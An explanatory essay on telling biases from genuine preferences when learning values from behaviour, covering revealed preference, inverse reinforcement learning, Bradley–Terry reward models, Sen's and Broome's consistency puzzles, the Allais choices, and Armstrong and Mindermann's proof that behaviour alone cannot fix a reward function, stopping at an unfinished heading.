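# Telling bias from preference when learning values from behaviour

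## Preferences, choices and the methods that infer one from the other

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to work out what people want by watching what they do. A shop infers tastes from purchases, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer trains a chatbot on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The inference is easy when a person's choices are consistent, but they often conflict. Anyone learning values from behaviour must then treat each conflict either as a mistake to correct or as something the person wants. Researchers disagree about whether this can be done without a normative judgement, meaning one about what the person ought to choose or which choices should count.

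In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They argue that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what the person values. The problem is more acute if the smoker has also paid for a course to quit, because both sides of the conflict are then things the smoker has done.

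If the smoker wants to smoke, paying the course fee was a mistake, prompted by a bad cough or a nagging spouse, and a helpful system that manages the household shopping would keep cigarettes on the weekly order and ask for a refund. If the smoker wants to quit but gives in, lighting up is the mistake, and the system should take cigarettes off the order and put the course sessions in the calendar. If the smoker wants both in different circumstances, such as a cigarette with friends after work but none at home near the baby, with the course as a way to stop smoking at home, then neither choice is an error and the system should tell the occasions apart.

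All three accounts fit the same bank statements and full ashtray, but they imply incompatible kinds of help. The system cannot avoid choosing, because leaving cigarettes off the order is also a decision.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the method, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an option X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. *Revealed preference* is the ranking an observer builds this way, on the assumption that people choose the option they rank highest.

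Such a ranking exists only if the choices are consistent with one another. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. *Transitivity* requires that someone who ranks a cigarette at least as high as nicotine gum, and gum at least as high as nothing, also ranks the cigarette at least as high as nothing. *Independence from irrelevant alternatives* requires that options the person would not have taken don't affect the choice. A smoker who picks the cigarette from a table that holds a cigarette, gum and a mint must still pick it after someone removes the mint.

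Economists often test whether choices fit a ranking by using the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and leaves X from another set containing both. When choices from every possible set of options obey the axiom, a single complete and transitive ranking reproduces them all. If there are finitely many options, an observer can replace the ranking with numbers, giving better options higher numbers.

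The mathematics so far concerns only when a ranking exists. Many economists also hold that a rational person's preferences must be transitive. Their best-known argument imagines a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dealer ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. After three swaps, the collector has the original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument works only if the collector remains willing to pay something for each swap, regardless of earlier swaps.

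The smoker fails the weak axiom if an observer lists the options as "smoke" and "abstain", because lighting up reveals a preference for smoking and paying for the course reveals a preference for abstaining. This is an *inconsistency*, a pattern of choices that no single stable ranking of the options, as the observer describes them, could produce. The conflict may disappear if the observer splits "smoke" into "smoke after work" and "smoke at home", as the third account of the smoker proposes. If it remains, the axiom shows that the choices are inconsistent but not which of them to discard.

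### From behaviour to a reward function

Most behaviour is a series of steps whose consequences come later. A ranking of options isn't enough to describe it, so machine learning researchers use additional terms. A *state* is the situation a person is in, such as being at home at eight in the morning with a packet of cigarettes in the drawer. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as smoking a cigarette or leaving the drawer shut. A *policy* specifies what the person does in every state. A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number representing how much the person values it.

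Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the link between a person's values and behaviour as a *planner*, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair (*p*, *R*) is a *decomposition* of the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

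The three possible explanations of the smoker's behaviour correspond to three ways of decomposing it into a reward and a planner. The first combines a high reward for smoking with a planner that usually maximises it but errs under pressure at the course desk. The second combines a high reward for abstaining with a planner that errs under temptation, perhaps because of hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for whatever comes soonest. The third combines a reward that varies with time and company with a planner that makes no mistakes. All three pairs produce the same policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which pair is the true one.

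*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, given assumptions about the planner. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. An IRL algorithm starts instead from a record of behaviour. It tries out a reward function, computes how someone with those rewards and the assumed planner would act, and adjusts the rewards until the predicted behaviour matches the record as closely as possible.

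A programmer who only wanted to copy the behaviour could skip the rewards and learn directly which action goes with which state. IRL's advantage comes in new situations. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the field in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe what they believe to be its largest published application. Engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, then used the estimates to recommend routes, improving a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust also show that economists independently developed much the same mathematics to forecast how people would respond to untried policies. For the smoker, the choice of decomposition matters once a system acts on the reward function it has inferred. It would try to get the smoker more of whatever it had inferred,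 whereas a copy of the smoker's habits would go on buying cigarettes.

### Boltzmann rationality and the Bradley–Terry model

Nobody picks the best option every time, so IRL needs a planner that leaves room for lapses. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that reduces, for an option *c* from a set *C*, to

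$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of option *c*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a chain of decisions, the long-run value of an action replaces its immediate reward.

Suppose our smoker gets a reward of 2 from smoking and 1 from abstaining. With β = 1, the probability of smoking is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 73 percent. With β = 0, the smoker chooses at random, with a 50 percent chance of each option. With β = 3, the probability of smoking rises to 95 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as β grows.

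IRL runs this calculation backwards. Suppose the smoker has a cigarette within reach on 100 occasions and lights up on 95. The odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so β times the difference in reward must equal 2.94. The data determine only this product, so the difference is 2.94 if β is 1 and 0.98 if β is 3. For every positive β, however, smoking comes out as the more valuable option, because the smoker does it more often. If a modeller counts the course fee as one more choice between smoking and abstaining, the tally becomes 95 to 6 and the estimated product falls only from 2.94 to 2.76.

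Evans and colleagues had this danger in mind. Random lapses cancel out over many observations, but giving in to the same temptation every day does not. An observer who treats it as noise will conclude that the person never much wanted to resist.

The noise can also be interpreted in two ways. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, so the smoker chose a worse option on the five occasions without a cigarette. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive the same formula from a person who always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer can only partly see. On their derivation, the smoker had a good reason to abstain on each of those five occasions. The two derivations give identical probabilities, but only the first implies that the smoker made mistakes.

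When the data are comparisons between pairs, the standard tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In the notation of Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, each item *i* has a positive strength π*ᵢ* (here a number, not a policy), and the probability that *i* wins against *j* is

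$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward, π*ᵢ* = exp(*rᵢ*), the choice probability becomes exp(*rᵢ*) / (exp(*rᵢ*) + exp(*rⱼ*)), which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Strengths of 7.39 and 2.72 give the same 73 percent as before. Hamilton and colleagues also show that the model follows from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. The axiom, a probabilistic version of independence from irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds of choosing a cigarette over gum to stay the same whatever other options are available.

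The Bradley–Terry model matters for AI because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind people pick. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents Bradley–Terry as RLHF's foundational preference model but acknowledges that real comparisons violate its assumptions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bradley–Terry underlies the most common way of training a *reward model*, the component that scores answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says reward modelling and IRL share one high-level problem, although specialists usually treat them as separate subjects.

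Jeon and colleagues model comparisons and demonstrations with the same formula, changing only the set of options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two options shown. In a demonstration, the person implicitly chooses among all the courses of action open at the time.

If the smoker then compares two descriptions of the coming year, one with cigarettes and one without, and picks the one without, the formula assigns the higher reward to abstaining. When applied to the smoker's actual smoking, it assigns the higher reward to smoking. A modeller who wants to combine the two kinds of evidence has to choose a β for each. Choosing a lower β for smoking than for answering questions means trusting the smoker's answers more than the smoker's habits. The formula doesn't specify how to choose these values.

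### Prediction, psychology and authority

In the essay "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, opinions about what ought to happen and actual conduct. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asked, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). The word "reward" is easily overloaded in the same way, so it helps to separate three questions that a reward function can seem to answer at once.

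*Prediction* means forecasting what a person will choose, and further observation settles whether the forecast is right. A forecast that a smoker will light up on 95 occasions in 100 is right or wrong regardless of what the smoker wants. Rawat and Rust note that an analyst can always make a model fit the observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, so the fit is no evidence that the person has those rewards.

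What a person wants is a question of *psychology*, and scholars disagree about what kind of fact would answer it. Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern of choice, which would make the psychological question one of prediction. Others hold, as the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues, that preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. The smoker's case favours the second view, since we already know the pattern of choice and what the smoker wants is still an open question. But there may be no single state to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. The smoker may well be disposed to smoke, like smoking, and judge it better to stop.

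The question of which of the person's choices should count is one of *authority*. Even with a complete and correct account of the smoker's psychology, including the strength of every craving and the depth of every regret, the shopping system would still have to serve either the craving or the regret. Two people who agreed on every fact about the smoker could disagree about which it should serve. One might say that the considered judgement should win because the smoker stands by it on reflection. The other might reply that people say all sorts of virtuous things about themselves, and that what they do day after day, at their own expense, deserves more respect.

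Even so, this might require little normative judgement. Someone could accept one modest principle, "help people get what they want", and leave the rest to science. If psychologists can establish that the smoker wants to quit, then lighting up is a mistake regardless of anyone's opinion about smoking. The proposal depends on whether psychologists can find out what the smoker wants without first deciding which of the smoker's attitudes to look for.

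Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs "normative assumptions", by which they mean any key assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot supply. Such an assumption might still be a factual claim about how minds work rather than a judgement about what anyone ought to choose. Their conclusion therefore leaves open whether an observer needs a normative judgement to infer what a person wants from what they will choose, or to decide from there which choices should count. If either step does need one, every system that learns values from behaviour already contains such a judgement, whether or not its designers noticed making it.

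## When two choices count as inconsistent

Whether two choices conflict depends, as it did for the smoker, on how the observer describes the options. The observer has to settle this before deciding whether a conflict is a mistake. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem using simpler cases, many about food and holidays. They disagree about whether an observer can pick the right description without judging what it is reasonable for people to care about.

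### Sen's dinner guest

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a guest at a dinner table who can take the last apple from the fruit basket or go without. She goes without. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let *x* stand for taking nothing, *y* for taking the apple and *z* for taking the second apple, and let *C* give her choice from each set of options:

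$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}$$

The guest fails the weak axiom of revealed preference because she picks nothing when she could have had the apple, then picks the apple when she could have had nothing. She also fails Chernoff's condition, a weaker requirement under which someone who rejects *y* in favour of *x* cannot switch to *y* merely because more options are added. No single ranking of *x*, *y* and *z* reproduces both choices.

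Yet the guest has made no error, because she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, compare the guest with people whose choices change with the menu for a different reason. In Luce and Raiffa's (1957) example, a restaurant customer offered steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. The customer switches because, in the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and a mediocre restaurant would ruin a steak. In another case, a woman agrees to have coffee with a man she met a few hours ago, but goes home when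 he adds that they could also smoke marijuana.

The customer prefers a good steak to fish and fish to a bad steak, whichever menu the waiter brings. The longer menu is only evidence about how good the steak is, so an observer could state these preferences without mentioning the menu. The dinner guest's preferences can't be stated this way, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. The difference matters to a system acting for these people. If it already knew the restaurant was good, it should order steak from either menu, but however much it knew about the apple, it would still have to count the other apples.

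One way to make the guest consistent is to include the menu in each option, so that "an apple from a basket of one" and "an apple from a basket of two" count as different options. Each option is then a pair (*x*, *A*), where *A* is the menu, and no option appears on two menus. Consistency conditions compare what a person does with the same options on different occasions, so they have nothing left to compare. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, they become logically impossible to violate. This method would make any pattern of choices consistent, even an arbitrary one such as taking an apple only when the number of pears is prime.

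The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed a narrower repair, which removes from each menu whatever social norms forbid. When the basket holds one apple, the guest can then only take nothing, so both her choices fit a ranking that puts apples first. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms they care about. Someone who adores mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango but leave the last pear. To describe this person's options properly, an observer has to know which norms matter to them and how much, and cannot learn this from the choices alone.

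A person who fails a consistency test may therefore be incoherent, or the observer's list of options may leave out something the person cares about. Programmers who use inverse reinforcement learning can make the same omission when they list the states. If the states record only whether the guest has an apple, she looks erratic, and a Boltzmann-rational model will attribute her refusals to noise.

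### Maurice's holidays and Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome turned this difficulty into an argument about rationality itself in *Weighing Goods* (1991). The main character is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells the story, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains for his own sofa would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't trouble him in this way, since he thinks of it as cultured. With ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences form a cycle:

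$$\text{home} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home}$$

Maurice can break the cycle by counting staying at home as two options, according to what he gave up:

$$\text{home}_{\text{not Rome}} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home}_{\text{not mountains}}$$

This seems fair to Maurice, but Filipović shows how easily others could take advantage of it. Herb is buying shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, Renault to Volkswagen, and Fiat to Renault, so his preferences form a cycle for no good reason. But if he splits Fiat into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", his preferences form a consistent ranking, just as Maurice's do.

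Broome's argument starts from cases like these. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs it in numbered steps, which come to roughly the following:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, and an observer can make them transitive by splitting one option into two.
3. The same move works on any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the observer can put "A instead of B" at the top of a ranking and "A instead of C" at the bottom.
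4. If observers may split options however they like, transitivity therefore rules out no pattern of choice.
5. To give transitivity any force, they must either refuse some splits or insist that a rational person would be indifferent between the two halves.
6. Both remedies amount to saying that a particular preference is irrational, and transitivity cannot supply that judgement.

Broome was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that combinations of preferences can be irrational but no single preference can. He concluded that moderate Humeans must either accept every pattern of choice or criticise individual preferences. An observer looking for biases must likewise either find no inconsistencies or decide which differences people may reasonably care about.

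A weaker standard of consistency doesn't help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists let people leave some options unranked, provided they could fill in the gaps without breaking transitivity. They can always do so if each option is defined to include the menu it appears on. Each menu gives a small ranking with the chosen option above the rejected ones, and since no two menus share an option, an observer can join the small rankings into a single long one.

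### Which differences count

Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a *justifier*, and in his theory it has to affect how good the outcome is. If staying at home is cowardly when Maurice could have gone to the mountains, and cowardice makes an outcome worse, then his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and he is consistent. For an investor who cares only about returns, a Fiat share is worth the same whether the alternative was Renault or Volkswagen, so Herb's cycle remains.

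Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, but the rule depends on values the observer has to supply. Someone who sees nothing cowardly in avoiding cliffs will refuse to split "home" and will call Maurice inconsistent on the same evidence. In a harder variant from Filipović, Maurice knows he would spend the holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse in a way that counts, which is the question the rule was supposed to answer. If it does count, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred of Fiat doesn't, since in both cases a particular alternative causes an unpleasant feeling.

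Perhaps the observer can avoid judging cowardice by asking Maurice about it. *Rational preference* (Dreier, 1996) defends a Humean position along these lines. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers hiking because he cares how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. If he does care, he may split the option. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. The observer then only has to establish what Maurice noticed and cared about.

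People can invent reasons on request, so Dreier also proposed a test. Maurice's new ranking puts home without cowardice above the mountains. He can never make that choice, because once someone offers him the mountains, staying at home becomes cowardly. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, takes from economics books a definition on which preferring A to B means being disposed to choose A over B. This definition hardly allows for a preference that no choice could express, but Dreier thinks people can discover such preferences by imagination. Maurice pictures home without the cowardice and asks himself whether he would like it better than the mountains. If he wouldn't, he violates transitivity even after the split, so the requirement still rules something out. Because the test depends on what Maurice imagines, someone who has only a record of his behaviour cannot run it.

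Mamou doubts that the test picks out the right people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, but she fails the test because she would choose skiing over home in any circumstances. Her friend Alanis is just like her, except that she enjoys the relief of having escaped Rome more than she enjoys skiing. Alanis passes the test, but for a reason unrelated to the cycle. Dreier could require people to examine every pair of imaginary options, but Mamou thinks that would demand too much of them.

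Filipović objects that Herb also passes the test. Herb can sincerely say that he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and he has all the other imaginary preferences that the test requires. I expect a defender of Dreier to answer that Herb's choices are inconsistent given his own aims.

Herb wants only high returns, and his hatred of Fiat has nothing to do with returns, so the observer can reject the split using only Herb's own standards. This answer works as long as people's aims are as clear as Herb's. If he also wanted to avoid holding shares he hates, the split would be legitimate.

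Mamou defends the Humean differently, arguing that anyone who applies decision theory assumes that the description of the options already includes everything the person cares about. Given a description, transitivity does rule out some preferences. The description itself comes from a separate theory, which might, as Philip Pettit suggested, start from the properties that people desire. This keeps transitivity as a requirement, but an observer still needs the separate theory before calling anyone inconsistent. Filipović argues that such a theory must either accept whatever the person finds relevant, which permits nearly every cycle of preferences, or overrule the person, which requires a normative claim.

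### A concern the person would rather not have

Suppose Maurice does care about being a coward but wishes he didn't. He thinks of the worry as a leftover from school and would love to spend a holiday at home without it. The answer to Dreier's question is clearly yes, because the worry is why he chooses the mountains. The observer therefore counts "home" as two different options, which makes Maurice's choices consistent, and a system that relies on those choices books the mountains whenever the alternative is staying at home. By Maurice's own account, the system is helping him give in to a worry he wants to be rid of.

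A defender could reply that the question was only whether Maurice is consistent. His worry affects what he chooses, so the two ways of staying at home differ for him, and his wish to be free of the worry is one more fact about his psychology. That is right, and a description that left out the worry would predict his choices badly. But if consistency is judged this way, calling Maurice consistent no longer implies that his choice should stand.

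An observer might count only the concerns that Maurice endorses on reflection. The worry then no longer counts, the two ways of staying at home become one option, the cycle returns, and choosing the mountains looks like the mistake. Alternatively, the observer might count every concern that moves him, in which case there is no mistake. Both rules rely on Maurice's own attitudes, yet they classify the same choice in opposite ways. If asked, Maurice may say which concern should take priority, but acting on his answer means deciding that his considered opinion outranks his other attitudes. Dreier's reply therefore works for people who are at peace with what they care about, but not for the smoker who wants to quit.

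### Money pumps

Financial loss might seem a more neutral test. Philosophers call a scheme like the stamp dealer's a *money pump*, and they use it to argue against cyclic preferences without referring to cowardice or good manners.

Suppose a dealer tries this on Maurice, who is planning to stay at home although he could go mountaineering. Maurice pays ten dollars for each of three trades: home for mountaineering, mountaineering for Rome, and Rome for home. If "home" is a single option, he has spent thirty dollars to get back what he had. If it is two, his thirty dollars took him from the option he ranks lowest, home after refusing the mountains, to the one he ranks highest, home after refusing Rome. The argument works only if Maurice regards the home he ends up with as the same option he started with.

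The dealer can now offer the mountains again, which moves Maurice from his best option to his worst before he has agreed to anything. Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and did not consider it evidence of irrationality. Filipović disagrees because the dealer has no secret knowledge and uses no trick beyond making an offer. If losing money in this way is a sign of irrationality, splitting the options does not protect Maurice. Filipović concludes that money pumps can support transitivity only for options described as dealers would describe them, and reasonable people like Maurice often have cyclic preferences among options described that way.

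The danger also seems remote in practice. Filipović cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig that covered more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms of rationality and found no evidence that anyone had turned these people into money pumps. People can avoid being exploited this way by taking the first acceptable option and refusing further trades.

Filipović proposes describing options coarsely, as home, Rome and mountains, and no longer requiring transitivity in every situation. Rules for good decisions would then depend on the situation. This ends the argument over how finely to divide options, but an observer must still decide which situations permit a cycle, and so whether Maurice's preferences deserve respect when Herb's do not.

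### The Allais choices

Descriptions matter just as much when the options are gambles. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices, one between gambles 1A and 1B and the other between 2A and 2B:

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of 1 million dollars | Chance of 5 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 2B | 90% | 0% | 10% |

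Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. According to expected utility theory, a rational person gives each outcome a number *u*, its utility, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. With payoffs in millions, preferring 1A to 1B means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves

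$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring 2B to 2A means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

This is the reverse of the earlier result, so no utilities for the three sums of money can fit both choices. Together, the choices violate the *independence* axiom, which here requires people to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Gambles 1A and 1B share an 89 percent chance of a million, and 2A and 2B share an 89 percent chance of nothing. Without those shared parts, choosing between 1A and 1B is the same as choosing between 2A and 2B.

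The calculation treats "nothing" as the same outcome throughout. But someone who gets nothing from 1B has turned down a certain million, and may regret it bitterly. If the regret lowers the utility of that outcome by *r*, preferring 1A requires only that

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,(u(0) - r)$$

Both choices now fit if *r* is large enough. Suppose the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 10 and 11.5. Gamble 2B is worth 1.15 and 2A is worth 1.10, so the person takes 2B. Gamble 1A is worth 10 and 1B is worth 10.05 minus 0.01*r*, so the person takes 1A if *r* is more than 5, which is half the utility of a million dollars.

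This repair depends on a claim about what the person feels, and that claim could be false. Suppose the organisers settle every gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, and ticket 1 pays nothing under 1B and 2B but a million under 1A and 2A. Someone who chose 2B and drew ticket 1 would know that 2A would have paid a million. If this caused the same regret as before, the observer would have to subtract 0.01*r* from 2B as well, and the contradiction would return. The repair works only for people who would regret missing a certain million more than missing a million they had only a small chance of winning.

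 In other words, having given up a certainty must hurt in a way that an unlucky ticket doesn't.

Even if the regret is real, an observer has to decide whether it counts. That depends on whether it is rational to care about regret, under Broome's rule, or on whether the person does care about it, under Dreier's approach. Dreier's approach therefore has the same difficulty as before with people who feel regret but think it foolish. How people react when someone points out the contradiction is a separate question that experiments can address.

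Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends the choices without redescribing any outcome. Under her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, people can give extra weight to a gamble's worse results. She argues that doing so is rational even though expected utility theory cannot capture the resulting preferences. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs hold that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Pettigrew adds that expected utility theory can capture these preferences. The same pair of choices can therefore count as an error, a sensible response to regret, or a reasonable attitude to risk.

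### Scope neglect

Sometimes the dispute is over how to describe the person's goal. Suppose someone would give 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds from an oil spill and the same 80 dollars to save 200,000. Psychologists call this *scope neglect* and usually class it as a bias. It is a bias if the donor's goal is to save as many birds as possible, because saving a hundred times as many should then be worth more money to them. If the goal is the satisfaction of having helped, and both gifts are equally satisfying, the donor has made no mistake.

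A system that assumed the donor wanted to save birds would send the money wherever it saved the most. One that assumed the donor wanted to feel good about giving would look for the cheapest appeal that produced the same feeling. The second system would insult many donors, which is some evidence that they care about the birds, but that evidence comes from what they would say about their giving, not from the giving itself.

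Psychologists could class the donations as scope neglect, a bias, only by assuming that the donor's goal was to save birds, so that classification can't be used as evidence of the goal. More generally, an observer who uses a list of known biases to work out what people want is relying on the descriptions of their goals that went into the list.

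## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

An observer with enough data might hope to learn which of a person's choices were mistakes from behaviour alone, without a list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann examined the case most favourable to this hope. Their observer already has a description of the states and actions, knows what each action leads to, and knows the person's entire policy. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do, and further observation would add nothing. The only remaining task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

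### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Any decomposition of the policy, with *p*(*R*) = π, is a *compatible* pair. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, for every policy π and every reward function *R* there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function goes in.
2. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

The theorem also implies that, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Conversely, an observer can start from any reward function, however absurd, and find a planner that turns it into the smoker's behaviour.

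The planner in the proof hardly describes a person, since someone who behaved the same way whatever they wanted would not be acting on their wants. But the observer can't reject it on the evidence, because its predictions are perfect. The same difficulty appears in the probability an observer would assign to the behaviour if the reward function were *R*:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

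Here *P*(*p*) is how likely the observer thought each planner was before seeing any behaviour. Without those numbers the formula has no value.

Users of inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged and does no harm. Rawat and Rust describe a larger family of equivalent rewards, which remains even when the observer knows the planner. Take any function *h* that gives each state a number, and replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

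$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where γ is the weight on the next period and *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* leads from state *s* to *s′*. In effect, the smoker receives a payment on entering a state and hands it back on leaving, so behaviour stays the same. Analysts can remove this ambiguity by fixing one reward in every state in advance, which leaves as many unknown rewards as the policy has free values. Watching a rational agent in many environments also helps. Neither remedy need work when the planner is unknown too, and the competing reward functions may then recommend opposite actions.

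To measure the possible damage, let *V* be the total reward that a policy earns in the long run, with an asterisk for the most that any policy could earn. The *regret* of a policy π is its shortfall:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

A system that knows nothing about *R* still has to follow some policy. Whichever it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible:

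$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The reason is that no policy can do well under both a reward function and its negative. What π earns under *R* it loses under −*R*, so when we add the two regrets, π drops out:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V_R^{*} + V_{-R}^{*}$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and the worst policy under *R*, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap gives the bound. Suppose a system decides whether the smoker gets a cigarette in each of two situations, and each decision gives a reward between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 4. A system that tosses a coin each time has an expected regret of at most 2, and no policy can guarantee less.

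Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for agents whose reward signal might be corrupt. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, thought adapting the bound had taken little work and advised giving more space to the paper's other result, about simplicity.

### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose the smoker smokes with friends after work and leaves the packet alone at home. All five pairs below are compatible with this policy.

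| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What a system maximising the reward would arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Smokes with friends and abstains at home, whatever the rewards | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for smoking with friends or abstaining at home, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cigarettes with friends, none at home |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for smoking with friends or abstaining at home, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Cigarettes at home, none with friends |
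| Wants to quit | 1 for abstaining anywhere, 0 for smoking | Takes the best action at home but the worst one when friends are smoking | No cigarettes |
| Wants to quit, negated | −1 for abstaining anywhere, 0 for smoking | Takes the worst action at home but the best one when friends are smoking | Cigarettes everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann's examples of *degenerate* pairs are the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The indifferent pair stores the whole behaviour in the planner, while the greedy and anti-greedy pairs store it in the reward function. The smoker never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes one every time under the anti-greedy pair.

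The bottom row comes from a general recipe. For any planner *p*, define its negative −*p* as the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat the opposite one, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

and every compatible pair has a compatible opposite. A system has four ways to distribute cigarettes over two situations, and the table contains a justification for each of them.

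### Why simplicity does not help

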